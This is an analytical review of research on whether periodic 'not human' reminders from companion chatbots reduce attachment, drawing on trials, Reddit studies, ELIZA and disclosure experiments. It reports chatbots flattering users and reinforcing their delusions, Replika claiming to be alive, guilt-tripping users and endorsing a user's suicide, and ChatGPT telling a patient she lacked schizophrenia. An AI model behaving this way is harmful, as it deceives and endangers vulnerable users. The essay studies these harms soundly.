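*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which differed in format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or whatever they liked). They then measured participants' loneliness, time with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, meaning how much participants felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it.

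Participants who chatted longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent at the end of the month. They also socialised less and showed more problematic use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores, age and gender. The link with chatting time was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness.

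This is weaker evidence than the word "trial" suggests. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to ChatGPT more. Hedrih (2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries which suggests that loneliness leads people to use chatbots, and that using them may then make people lonelier. The first version of the MIT and OpenAI paper reported some advantages for voice over text, but the abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

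"Heavy use" was also very light by the standards of the reminder laws. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Over four weeks, the average participant talked to ChatGPT for about two and a half hours, less than the three hours New York allows in a single chat before the first periodic reminder. Nearly three-quarters had never used a companion chatbot. The results are therefore weak evidence about someone who spends every evening with Replika, although if differences appear at ten or twenty minutes a day, it is reasonable to worry about three hours a day.

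A French trial answers the causal question better. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial included 12,365 people, half of them in the chatbot group, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026). The economists had published their analysis plan in January 2026, which limits their freedom to pick convenient results afterwards.

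The chatbot group came to feel lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group. Its members also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the instruction to talk to a chatbot is the likely cause. Yet participants enjoyed the conversations. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some chats may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, making a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

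Other evidence suggests that chatbots can reduce loneliness. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes experiments in which people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with an empathetic chatbot, about as much as after talking to a human. Daily chats over a week also helped. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. These results and the French ones could both be right. A chat may lift someone's mood for an hour even if the daily habit slowly replaces dinners with friends, and housebound older people may have little social contact to replace.

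The French trial is good evidence that regular personal conversations with a chatbot can do harm, but it doesn't closely match the situation the reminder laws address, since participants only had to talk once a day and few are likely to have reached a third hour. The harm Fréget describes can also happen to people who know the chatbot is not human. Someone who spends forty minutes brooding with a chatbot over an argument with a sister, and then stays in, would probably do the same after reading that it is not human. A suggestion to call the sister might do more good. California's prompt to take a break is closer to such a suggestion than the reminder that the chatbot is not human, but both appear only after three hours.

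### When the user may not know

The commentary's premise is that users already know what a chatbot is. This seems least likely to be true of people who are losing touch with reality, and psychiatrists have proposed a mechanism by which a chatbot could make them worse.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), named after the psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other, describes a feedback loop between a chatbot and its user. Suppose a man suspects his colleagues are plotting against him and mentions it to a chatbot. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbot is likely to agree with him. Its reply is fluent and confident, and he reads it as an outside opinion that confirms his suspicion. He writes back with more conviction. His messages stay in the conversation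 and influence the chatbot's next reply, which expresses more suspicion too. The same process can strengthen his belief that the chatbot is a friend who understands him, and he may then see less of the people who would have told him he was wrong.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations, each ten turns long, between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. One copy played a user with varying degrees of paranoia whose team had not invited them to lunch, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personalities. A third copy rated each message for paranoia. The more paranoid the chatbot's message, the more paranoid the user's next one (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user's messages had the same relationship with the chatbot's replies (0.45). No human took part, so the simulation shows only that the loop can occur between language models.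 Two of the researchers report seeing similar dynamics in patients at British mental health clinics. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and do not know how common the problem is.

If the loop is real, these users probably differ from the contented Replika users in Laestadius's research. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. They are also more often isolated, so they have fewer people to check a belief with. Some may no longer know that the chatbot is a machine. Psychiatric Times (2026) notes that some users of companion apps have difficulty telling virtual relationships from real ones. Someone in that position would learn something from being told "you are talking to an AI", and repeating the reminder makes sense because the loop runs again with every message. Even if most users know they are talking to an AI, that is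 no reason to withhold the reminder from the few who don't.

Even so, a reminder that a chatbot is not human addresses only some delusions. The man who suspects his colleagues never thought the chatbot was a person, and he might even trust it more because a machine has no stake in the office. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study on general knowledge questions in which people's belief that a chatbot was intelligent was a better predictor of how much it swayed them than their belief that it was conscious. The July analysis of SB 243 mentions reports of chatbots telling users that they were divine, and a notice that a chatbot is an AI would not contradict a user's belief that an AI has chosen them as its prophet. The analysis also describes a woman with schizophrenia who, according to her sister, stopped taking her medication after ChatGPT told her she did not have the illness. She needed to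 hear that ChatGPT could be wrong and that she should speak to her doctor.

A person with a fixed delusion might not believe the notice. Someone convinced that a company is hiding its chatbot's consciousness, for example, would expect the company to deny it. A reminder seems more likely to help early on, while the person still has doubts, but a timer set for every three hours cannot detect that stage. Dohnány and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask patients about their chatbot use and encourage them to see chatbots as systems playing a role. They also recommend that developers build safeguards that tighten when a conversation shows signs that the user is vulnerable. They do not propose timed reminders.

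## Do users already know, and does knowing stop attachment?

The commentary's first two claims are that users know a chatbot is not human and that they become attached anyway. Much of the evidence for these claims comes from posts on internet forums, which mostly support them. But the posts also suggest that many attached users have beliefs about whether the chatbot has feelings, which a notice saying "not human" does not address.

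### The Replika forum study

In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop, Campos-Castillo and colleagues studied r/Replika, a Reddit forum about the companion chatbot Replika. In April 2021 they searched an archive of the forum for posts containing words linked to mental health, such as "lonely", "therapist" and "suicidal". After discarding empty, duplicate and irrelevant posts, they had 582 posts from 500 usernames, the oldest from June 2017.

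The researchers used grounded theory, which means they built their categories from the material rather than testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. Two of them labelled each incident in 90 posts, producing more than 70 labels. One then applied these labels to the whole collection, and the team met weekly to settle doubtful cases. Negative experiences came up in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, with some posts describing both. The team's central category was emotional dependence.

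Users generally recognised that Replika was not human. One directly expressed the commentary's second claim, writing that "she's not real" and that the two of them "really" loved each other. But several users mentioned forgetting that Replika was not human, and others asked, apparently sincerely, whether it was sentient. Laestadius left these users out when she told Kokal that people had formed relationships with Replika "fully aware of its status".

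Their confusion is understandable. Replika described itself as "real" and "alive", and when users asked if it was sentient, it gave answers such as "I might be". Its listing in Apple's app store described it as an AI so good that it "almost seems human" and said it "genuinely cares about you". This ambiguity seemed intentional to Laestadius and colleagues, who objected to it and wrote that developers of mental health chatbots are ethically obliged to tell users they are talking to an AI.

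The study's most distinctive finding is that users took on the chatbot's point of view. One felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and pictured her sitting by her phone, waiting. Another, who believed Replika could feel love and loneliness, wondered whether deleting it would be unethical. A third deleted it even though it "began to cry" at the news, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt. Laestadius and colleagues argue that this separates dependence on Replika from dependence on technologies like social media, because people don't keep using social media out of concern for an app's feelings.

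These users could feel bad about leaving Replika alone without thinking it was human, just as people feel bad about leaving a dog alone all day. A reminder that Replika is not human would have repeated something they did not dispute, which supports the commentary's doubts about such reminders. A message that Replika does not wait, miss anyone or cry would have contradicted the belief that was troubling them.

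Users also described distress when Replika behaved erratically. It called one user in a crisis "boring", and it agreed with another that it would be good if they killed themselves. One user, who had been looking for a girlfriend, was upset when their Replika went from being affectionate to making bizarre threats, including that it could steal their soul. It then said that it no longer loved them and was talking to other people. Some users found this behavior funny, but for someone who depended on the chatbot, it was more like a partner turning on them.

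Laestadius has linked suicidal feelings among Replika users to such behaviour, because it breaks the illusion, but the published study ties them mostly to a paywall. In late 2020 Replika's maker, Luka, moved many free features into a paid subscription, and some users who couldn't afford it mentioned self-harm and suicide. These users were losing access to a companion, which is different from realising that it isn't human. A reminder that Replika was software even comforted one user. After an update changed how Replika behaved, this user assumed that "even their Replika" hated them, and was thankful to learn from the forum that the update was to blame.

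All of this describes older chatbots. Replika launched in 2017, before sophisticated language models were available, according to Scientific American. In 2022 it still combined the company's own version of GPT-3 with scripted dialogue. Current chatbots are far more fluent. The abrupt shifts that upset these users are probably rarer now, and users probably have a stronger impression that somebody is there.

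### Teenagers and newer chatbots

Studies that include newer chatbots describe much the same combination. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people who use Replika or ChatGPT, found that users formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities, a combination it calls "bounded personhood."

The largest collection of such accounts concerns teenagers. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) used keywords to filter 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge whether each remaining writer was probably aged 13 to 17, from clues such as a stated age or a mention of exams. The same model picked out passages that each made a distinct point, and the researchers kept only those that matched the original post word for word. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts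 by 3,523 writers. Software clustered the quotations by similarity, and two of the researchers read the clusters and grouped them into 53 topics and seven themes.

The researchers concluded that knowing the AI was artificial "did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief, or distress". One user knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Chatbots sometimes encouraged this guilt. Another user reported that a character acted upset whenever the user mentioned being away for a while. One user regarded a character as dead after an update changed its personality, and someone else had a panic attack on waking up to find the site unavailable.

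A few accounts suggest that users don't always know exactly what they are dealing with. One user sometimes had trouble deciding whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. That person presumably knew that the chatbot was a chatbot, but didn't connect that knowledge to every memory of it.

Namvarpour and colleagues inferred the writers' ages and could not verify them. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 5% of those the model classed as written by teenagers were misclassified, and the model missed about a quarter of those it should have identified. The researchers also paraphrased the published accounts to protect the writers, so "knew it was not real" may not be the teenager's own wording. More important for the commentary, they did not compare users who knew that the AI was artificial with users who did not. Saying that awareness "did not prevent" distress therefore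 means only that the two occurred together. Awareness might still have made the distress milder, or kept other teenagers from becoming distressed.

Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, drew nearly the opposite lesson from similar material. Her team analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who thought they were, or might be, addicted to a chatbot. "Some users don't know that AI chatbots are not real because they're so convincing," she said in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). The team suggested reminders within the chat that the bot is not human, but did not test them. The article gives no figure for how many users were unaware. Among users with emotional attachments, building relationships with real people reduced dependence most. Shen's remark and the Replika users who forgot make it hard to say that all users know. Most of those who post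 seem to know, but experiments on whether people recognise an AI without a label can test this more directly.

### What forum posts cannot show

Forum posts are good evidence that something happens, but not of how often it happens. Replika had more than 10 million users in 2022, and the forum study used posts from 500 usernames, which the researchers found by searching for words like "depressed" and "panic attack". Negative posts outnumbered positive ones, but we can infer almost nothing about the average user from that. Laestadius and colleagues acknowledge that typical users' stories may differ from those on the forum, and Namvarpour and colleagues make no claim about how common the experiences they describe are.

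Posts also don't show causes. Most describe a single moment, so a reader can't tell whether attachment made a person unhappy or unhappiness made the person attached. Lonely Replika users generally said the loneliness came first. Other kinds of study don't fully solve this problem. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 works on the subject, 36 of them about dependence, and reports that problematic chatbot use correlates with symptoms of poor mental health.

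The most serious problem with the evidence for the commentary's second claim, though, is that it leaves out people who never post. Suppose 1,000 people download a companion chatbot, all knowing it is not human. For 900 of them, this knowledge spoils the conversation, and they delete the app within a week. The other 100 become attached, and some of them join a forum. A researcher who reads the forum will find that every attached user there knows the chatbot is not human, and may conclude that knowing makes no difference, even though it kept 900 of the 1,000 from becoming attached.

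The numbers are invented, and the true share could be close to zero. A study of attached users cannot settle this, because it leaves out everyone whom knowing kept from becoming attached. It can show that knowing does not always prevent attachment. That is enough to support the commentary's criticism of a lawmaker who thinks reminders will work for everybody, but it does not show that reminders never work.

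### ELIZA and the difference between knowing and feeling

Long before Replika, people responded to chatbots as if the programs understood them. In *ELIZA* (1966), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described a program that IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* counts as the first chatbot. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords. Each keyword triggered a rule for splitting the sentence into pieces, which ELIZA used to build a reply. If someone typed that they were depressed much of the time, it could answer that it was sorry to hear they were depressed, even though it had no representation of what depression is.

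Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Others, including his secretary, knew it was a machine. Weizenbaum (1967) wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that she had watched him work on the program, yet after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. The tendency to attribute understanding or empathy to a simple program is now called the ELIZA effect.

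The anecdote is famous but weak evidence, because the secretary may have wanted privacy from her boss rather than intimacy with his program, and one person's request shows little about people in general. Still, it illustrates how people can know what a chatbot is and yet find it "a bit sentient", as Laestadius puts it. She thinks policymakers may not have grappled with this. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) also describes users who know that a chatbot is programmed but still attribute intentions to it.

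Psychologists have a plausible explanation for how users can know a chatbot is not human and still become attached to it. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) cites research in which people's behaviour towards machines differs from their stated beliefs about them. A person may respond to a machine as if it had a mind during an interaction, then deny that it has one when asked later. If so, asking users whether they know what a chatbot is shows what they think when they step back from the conversation. Those beliefs may not guide them during it, for example when the chatbot says it was lonely without them.

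Reminding users that a chatbot is not human could affect them even if they already know it. Someone crying at a film knows that the actor isn't dying, but if the person in the next seat whispers that it's only a film, that may well stop the tears, and it may also annoy. A reminder could similarly bring to mind a belief that the user already holds but that wasn't influencing them at that moment. The effect might wear off within a minute, or users might learn to ignore the message, as people ignore most notices they have seen before.

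Reminders may also do less than expected because people can be attached to something without believing that it has a mind or returns their feelings. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that people form bonds with objects and with celebrities they have never met, and are more likely to do so when those close to them fail to provide security. Telling a widow that her husband's watch cannot love her would probably not weaken her attachment to it. To the extent that people value a chatbot in this way, or because it is available at 2 a.m., reminding them that it is not human does not address the reason for the bond.

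### Does a more human-seeming chatbot affect people more?

Whether this pessimism is right depends partly on how much anthropomorphism matters. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) offers some evidence from people who had not sought out a companion chatbot. The researchers recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned them to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished, including 78 in the chatbot group.

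Participants filled in surveys on their loneliness, social health and relationships. From day 7, the surveys also asked how much they thought Replika (or the word games) could feel pain or love, was conscious, could plan and seemed humanlike. The questions called Replika a chatbot, so nobody in that group can have thought it was a person, but they still differed in how much of a mind they attributed to it. Because everyone in the group knew Replika was not human, the researchers could relate only the differences in anthropomorphism, not in knowledge, to other things.

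The chatbot group did not differ significantly from the word-game group in loneliness, social health or reported effects on relationships. Within the chatbot group, people who anthropomorphized Replika more reported larger effects on their social interactions and relationships, whether good or bad (a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). They also tended to rate the effects as more positive, and this correlation rose from 0.61 on day 7 to 0.71 on day 21. People who wanted company at the start were more likely to anthropomorphize Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people were not (0.03).

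Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a pathway in which the wish for connection leads people to see a mind in the chatbot, and seeing a mind gives the chatbot more influence on their social lives. Their statistical model is consistent with this pathway but can't establish it, because they randomly assigned people to Replika or word games, not to seeing Replika as more or less human. Enjoying the chats could have led someone both to see Replika as humanlike and to credit it for a good week with the family. The pathway is also uncertain because anthropomorphism was not related to scores on a separate 18-item scale of social health, and because even among people playing word games, those who saw the games as more humanlike reported larger social effects (0.33).

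The people who saw the most mind in Replika thought it was doing them good. If the pathway is real, a reminder that made Replika seem less human might therefore remove a benefit, at least as users see it. However, these people chatted for ten minutes a day, so the finding may not apply to people who give up sleep or schoolwork for a chatbot.

The trial did not measure attachment directly. Four weeks after it ended, only 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using Replika, while 40 of the 65 word-game players had kept playing. Most people who know what a companion chatbot is and have used one for three weeks apparently feel no strong need to continue. Guingrich and Graziano cite a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues that did measure attachment. Participants who saw a chatbot as more humanlike reported somewhat stronger attachment. Participants encouraged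 to talk to a chatbot every day became more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

### Changing what people believe about a chatbot's mind

These are correlations. Testing whether a message can change a person's relationship with a chatbot requires giving different people different messages, as Banks and Li did in a small study of 46 people. They invited passers-by at fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum to meet "Jackie", a Replika companion the researchers had created. Half first read that Jackie draws answers from a database and simulates social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it". The other half read that Jackie reflects, responds thoughtfully and offers connection based on a "deep mind and emotion". Everyone then chatted with Jackie for 15 minutes and rated its potential as a companion.

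Both groups were sceptical, but those who had read the mindless description gave lower ratings for closeness (the sense of being in tune with Jackie and of caring and being cared for). The gap was less than one point on a seven-point scale and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The description made no significant difference to whether people thought Jackie could inspire or improve them.

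Everyone had signed up to meet an AI companion, so they knew what they were talking to, yet a message about its mind still seems to have mattered. The evidence is weak, though. When participants described Jackie in their own words after the chat, the two groups were about equally likely to mention signs of a mind, which suggests that many of them barely registered the description. No group read a neutral description, so the text describing Jackie as mindless may have lowered the ratings, or the other text may have raised them. Only two of the 46 participants regularly used a companion chatbot, and a description that slightly cools a first impression may have no effect on someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

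So people can know that a chatbot is not human and still be attached to it, and their attachment can also depend on how much the chatbot seems to feel. The wording of a reminder therefore matters. In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) agree with the commentary that "not human" is too little, but they conclude that notices should say more. They praise a North Carolina bill, SB624, which would require companions to disclose that they are not sentient, are statistical models that mimic conversation, and do not experience emotions such as love. New York's unsuccessful wording about human emotion would have covered part of this.

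Such a notice might do nothing for the user who wrote that "she's not real" and loved her regardless. It is more likely to help the user who imagined Replika waiting by the phone, since a message that nobody is waiting could make it easier to log off without guilt. But Replika often told users that it had missed them, and one notice every three hours would be a weak counter to that. Frei and Sparzynski themselves cite a law professor, Jeannie Marie Paterson, who thinks that users may never entirely give up the idea that a companion is real, even when explicitly told otherwise.

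Banks and Li cite the commentary and share its doubts about repeated reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminders may not weaken the bond, whereas Banks and Li worry that they could, by making people who get real support from a chatbot see it as a less suitable companion. They suggest that it may be better to leave users undecided about whether a chatbot has a mind. That would spare users who are content with their chatbot, but those who feel guilty about leaving it alone would still believe that someone is waiting for them.

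## Could reminders lead people to confide more?

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo claim that reminders may deepen attachment. For this to happen, a reminder must first make the user think about the chatbot not being human. The user must then expect that something non-human will not judge or gossip, and confide more as a result. Finally, confiding must make the user feel closer to the chatbot, and that closeness must turn into dependence.

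Suppose a man has been talking to a companion chatbot for three hours without mentioning that he has started drinking again. A reminder appears that the chatbot is not human. He thinks that software can't think less of him, so he tells it about the drinking. He feels relieved and closer to the chatbot, and by the next month he confides only in it. Each step is plausible, but some have much better evidence than others.

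### Do people expect less judgment from a chatbot?

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and rate what it would be like to share it with a chatbot and with a human. On average, they expected the human to be more judgmental (by 0.71 standard deviations) and slightly less likely to keep the experience private (by 0.17), but also more supportive (by 0.43).

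These averages combine two groups. About two-thirds of participants said they would rather tell the chatbot, and they expected it to be far less judgmental than a human. The other third expected no difference in judgment and trusted the human more to keep a secret. A reminder would give people like them no new reason to open up. But someone in the third hour of a chat with a companion chatbot probably resembles the majority, so this step should hold for most people who see periodic reminders.

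But the human in these studies was a stranger. In a separate survey of 981 people, 82% said they would choose a human for discussing personal issues and 25% said they would choose AI (they could choose both). That question didn't specify that the human was a stranger. People may also overestimate how harshly others will judge them. After chatting with a human stranger for five minutes, participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments rated that person as much less judgmental than they had expected.

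### Do people tell a computer more?

In the best-known experiment on this question, *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken health interview with an animated character that nodded, smiled and asked about matters such as sleep. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that software controlled the character. They told the others that a colleague in another room controlled it like a puppet and could see and hear them. In both groups, a person actually controlled the character in some interviews and software did in others.

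After exclusions, 154 people remained, 77 in each group. Those who believed they were talking to software reported less fear of being judged (an average score of 16.5, against 18.6) and made less effort to give a good impression (56.3, against 59.8). Who was really in control made no difference to either score. The effects were modest. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about half that.

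These scores come from questionnaires and do not measure what people revealed. The journal version of the research, led by Lucas, reported that people also answered more openly when they thought only a computer was involved, according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* Gratch and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis, which found that people disclosed more in questionnaires on a computer than by traditional methods, especially about illegal or stigmatised behaviour.

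But the participants who held back believed that a stranger was listening. One of them complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." People using Replika alone do not usually think anyone is listening, so a reminder that the chatbot is not human would not relieve a fear of being overheard.

In a 2018 study by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, 98 people chatted online with a partner, without an eavesdropper. The partner was always human, but the researchers told some participants that it was a chatbot. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their feelings about a problem or their schedule for the day. In Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, Ho reports that people disclosed as much when they were told their partner was a chatbot as when they were told it was human. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed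 a modest difference, but it does not support the idea that people confide more because a partner is not human.

More recent experiments have used real machines. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) combines three laboratory experiments in which 114 people answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a Google smart speaker. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that comparisons of this kind found no significant difference in the topics people chose. But topic is a poor measure of how deeply people confide, since a person might mention their marriage to both the human and the speaker but describe its problems to only one.

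Other evidence is mixed. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites research in which employees preferred to talk about stress or anxiety with an AI counsellor rather than a human one. But a review of research on human-like chatbots, *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), notes that some people put less effort into confiding in a chatbot when they need empathy, as in counselling, even if the subject embarrasses them.

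A likely explanation is that people want a confidant who won't judge them, which favours a machine, and who understands them, which has traditionally favoured a person. Chatbots have become much better at seeming to understand. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American users who had found a chatbot empathic. Most did not believe that it could care about them or share their feelings, but they still told it highly sensitive things because it grasped their situation in detail and gave useful help.

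These interviews support the commentary's point that people confide in chatbots they know are not human, but they don't show that people confide *because* the chatbot is not human. Cao and colleagues also cite studies in which human-like features made people disclose more. A reminder that made a chatbot seem less human could therefore lead users to confide less, as the American Psychological Association's reasoning implies.

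### Does confiding bring people closer to a chatbot?

Confiding builds closeness between people. Psychologists often explain this with social penetration theory, which holds that relationships develop as people's disclosures cover more topics (breadth) and become more personal (depth). *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence. A 1994 review found that we confide in people we like and come to like people after confiding in them. In a well-known 1997 experiment, participants grew close by answering a series of increasingly personal questions; small talk does not have the same effect.

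Unlike the partners in those experiments, a chatbot has no secrets to offer in return, and how partners take turns affects the result. Some chatbots pretend to confide. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes one whose disclosures encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, and another whose intimate disclosures created no intimacy.

The experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner offers some support for this step. Participants who discussed their feelings felt warmer towards their partner than those who discussed their schedule, and the effect was as large when they thought the partner was a chatbot as when they thought it was a person. However, a person wrote the supposed chatbot's replies, and the researchers measured warmth right after a single conversation.

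Over longer periods, it is harder to tell whether confiding or closeness comes first. *Replika in the Metaverse* summarises interviews with 18 Replika users, who moved from superficial chat to discussing their emotions as their trust grew. Confiding may have deepened these relationships, or it may have been a sign that they were deepening. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which people grow closer by sharing personal information and share more as they grow closer.

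A year-long study provides evidence for only one of these directions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Each time, they measured how much users confided in chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how far chatbots had become part of their everyday lives (which the researchers call "intensity").

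In this study, confiding looks more like a result of heavy use than a cause of it. If confiding drives attachment, people who confided more at the start should have gone on to use chatbots more intensively, or more for companionship. Once the researchers accounted for how people initially used chatbots, early confiding predicted neither (standardized coefficients −0.03 and 0.08, neither statistically significant). It also didn't predict who would still be using chatbots. People who used chatbots intensively at the start, however, confided more a year later (0.28).

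This weakens the commentary's argument but does not refute it. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey. Using a chatbot for companionship also differs from feeling attached to it, and two surveys a year apart could miss a bond that formed in the weeks after someone confided in a chatbot. The margin of error is also wide enough to include a small effect on companionship use.

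### Does the closeness become dependence?

The four-week ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI is a useful test of what confiding does, because the researchers assigned some participants more personal topics than others. Shi and colleagues used its data to compare whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues at the start and end of the month.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
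|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Whatever they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People who had personal conversations became more willing to have them with AI and less willing to have them with a human, while those who kept to impersonal topics hardly changed. The researchers assigned the topics at random and adjusted for participants' initial preferences, so the personal conversations probably caused the difference. This is the best evidence that confiding in a chatbot leads to more confiding. But the researchers measured only stated preferences, not whom participants turned to in their daily lives.

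Preferring to confide in a chatbot is different from depending on it emotionally, which the trial measured separately. Fang and colleagues report that, after adjusting for time spent chatting, people assigned to personal topics were slightly less emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything, but also slightly lonelier. The difference in dependence faded among people who chatted for longer each day, and among those heavier users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence. These effects are small and, as noted earlier, the revised abstract reports none that are significant, so they are not good evidence that confiding protects people. But the trial also gives no sign that a month of confiding made people more dependent.

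Signs of unhealthy reliance are common among people who already use companions, while visible harm is less common. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversation histories donated by 110 users of Replika and Character.AI. In 63.2% of the histories, they found at least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance, their term for reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They found evidence of harm in 10.5%. The true figure could be higher, since the histories include only harm that came up in the chats.

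Confiding may also affect how the chatbot behaves. Kwok and colleagues had simulated users send chatbots equally personal messages after different conversations. The chatbots' replies depended on how much the user had disclosed earlier, especially whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. These differences lasted for several turns after the conversation returned to lighter subjects. A reminder that prompted a confession could therefore influence the advice that followed. The researchers did not test whether these differences make real users more attached to a chatbot.

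### Can repeating a known fact change what people say?

The reminder itself is the weakest part of the argument. Gratch and Ho, with their colleagues, compared people who believed different things about their partner, whereas a periodic reminder repeats something the user almost certainly believes already. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no label still knew they had talked to a chatbot. None of the experiments on confiding described above interrupted a conversation to repeat what people already knew.

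In UW-Milwaukee's release, Campos-Castillo argues that users open up to a chatbot "precisely because they know it isn't human". If so, this knowledge has been encouraging them to confide since the conversation began, and it doesn't explain why they would confide more after a reminder than before it.

Repeating the reminder can matter only if users have stopped acting on their knowledge that the chatbot is not human, and are holding something back as a result. The man who is drinking again might be one such user. Perhaps he has told his companion for months that he is sober, and it has praised him each time. He knows that it is software but would still hate to disappoint it, so a reminder might make it easier to admit that he is drinking.

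Some research suggests that people do hold back in this way. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people who used an animated character became more concerned over time with making a good impression, while people who used a text-based system became less concerned. Many companion chats are in text. Monteith and colleagues mention that people sometimes give human-like chatbots more socially acceptable and less honest answers to sensitive questions. The Replika users who felt guilty about neglecting their companion were also treating it as if it had feelings to protect.

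On the other hand, many people who chat with a companion chatbot for three hours will have told it about their drinking in the first ten minutes, so the reminder can't lead them to confide more, at least on that subject.

Even if the man is still hiding it, the reminder would have to make him feel safe without making him feel alone. The commentary's argument works only if he notices that software won't judge him but doesn't dwell on the fact that it can't be proud of him or care about him. He might well notice both, and he might close the app instead of confessing. In the small museum and fairground study described earlier, people who read that a companion had no mind or emotions felt slightly less close to it after chatting, which is the opposite of what this part of the commentary predicts.

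The claim about confiding is therefore subject to the tension described earlier. If a reminder can lead people to confide by bringing back to mind the half-forgotten fact that a chatbot is not human, it might also weaken their attachment to the chatbot.

An operator could test this fairly easily by randomly showing some users a reminder and others a neutral interruption of the same length, such as a message about the time, then comparing how personal their next messages were. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used a language model to sort users' messages into three levels, from those that did not mention the user to those with sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content. The model agreed with human annotators 92% of the time on average. Counting messages at the highest level before and after each interruption would show whether the reminder leads people to confide more, less or about the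 same.

### Who else can read the conversation?

If reminders did make people confide more, that could harm even users who never became dependent, because companion platforms lack therapists' legal duty of confidentiality. Campos-Castillo told Higley that users can count on a chatbot not to turn others at school or work against them only as long as there is no privacy breach.

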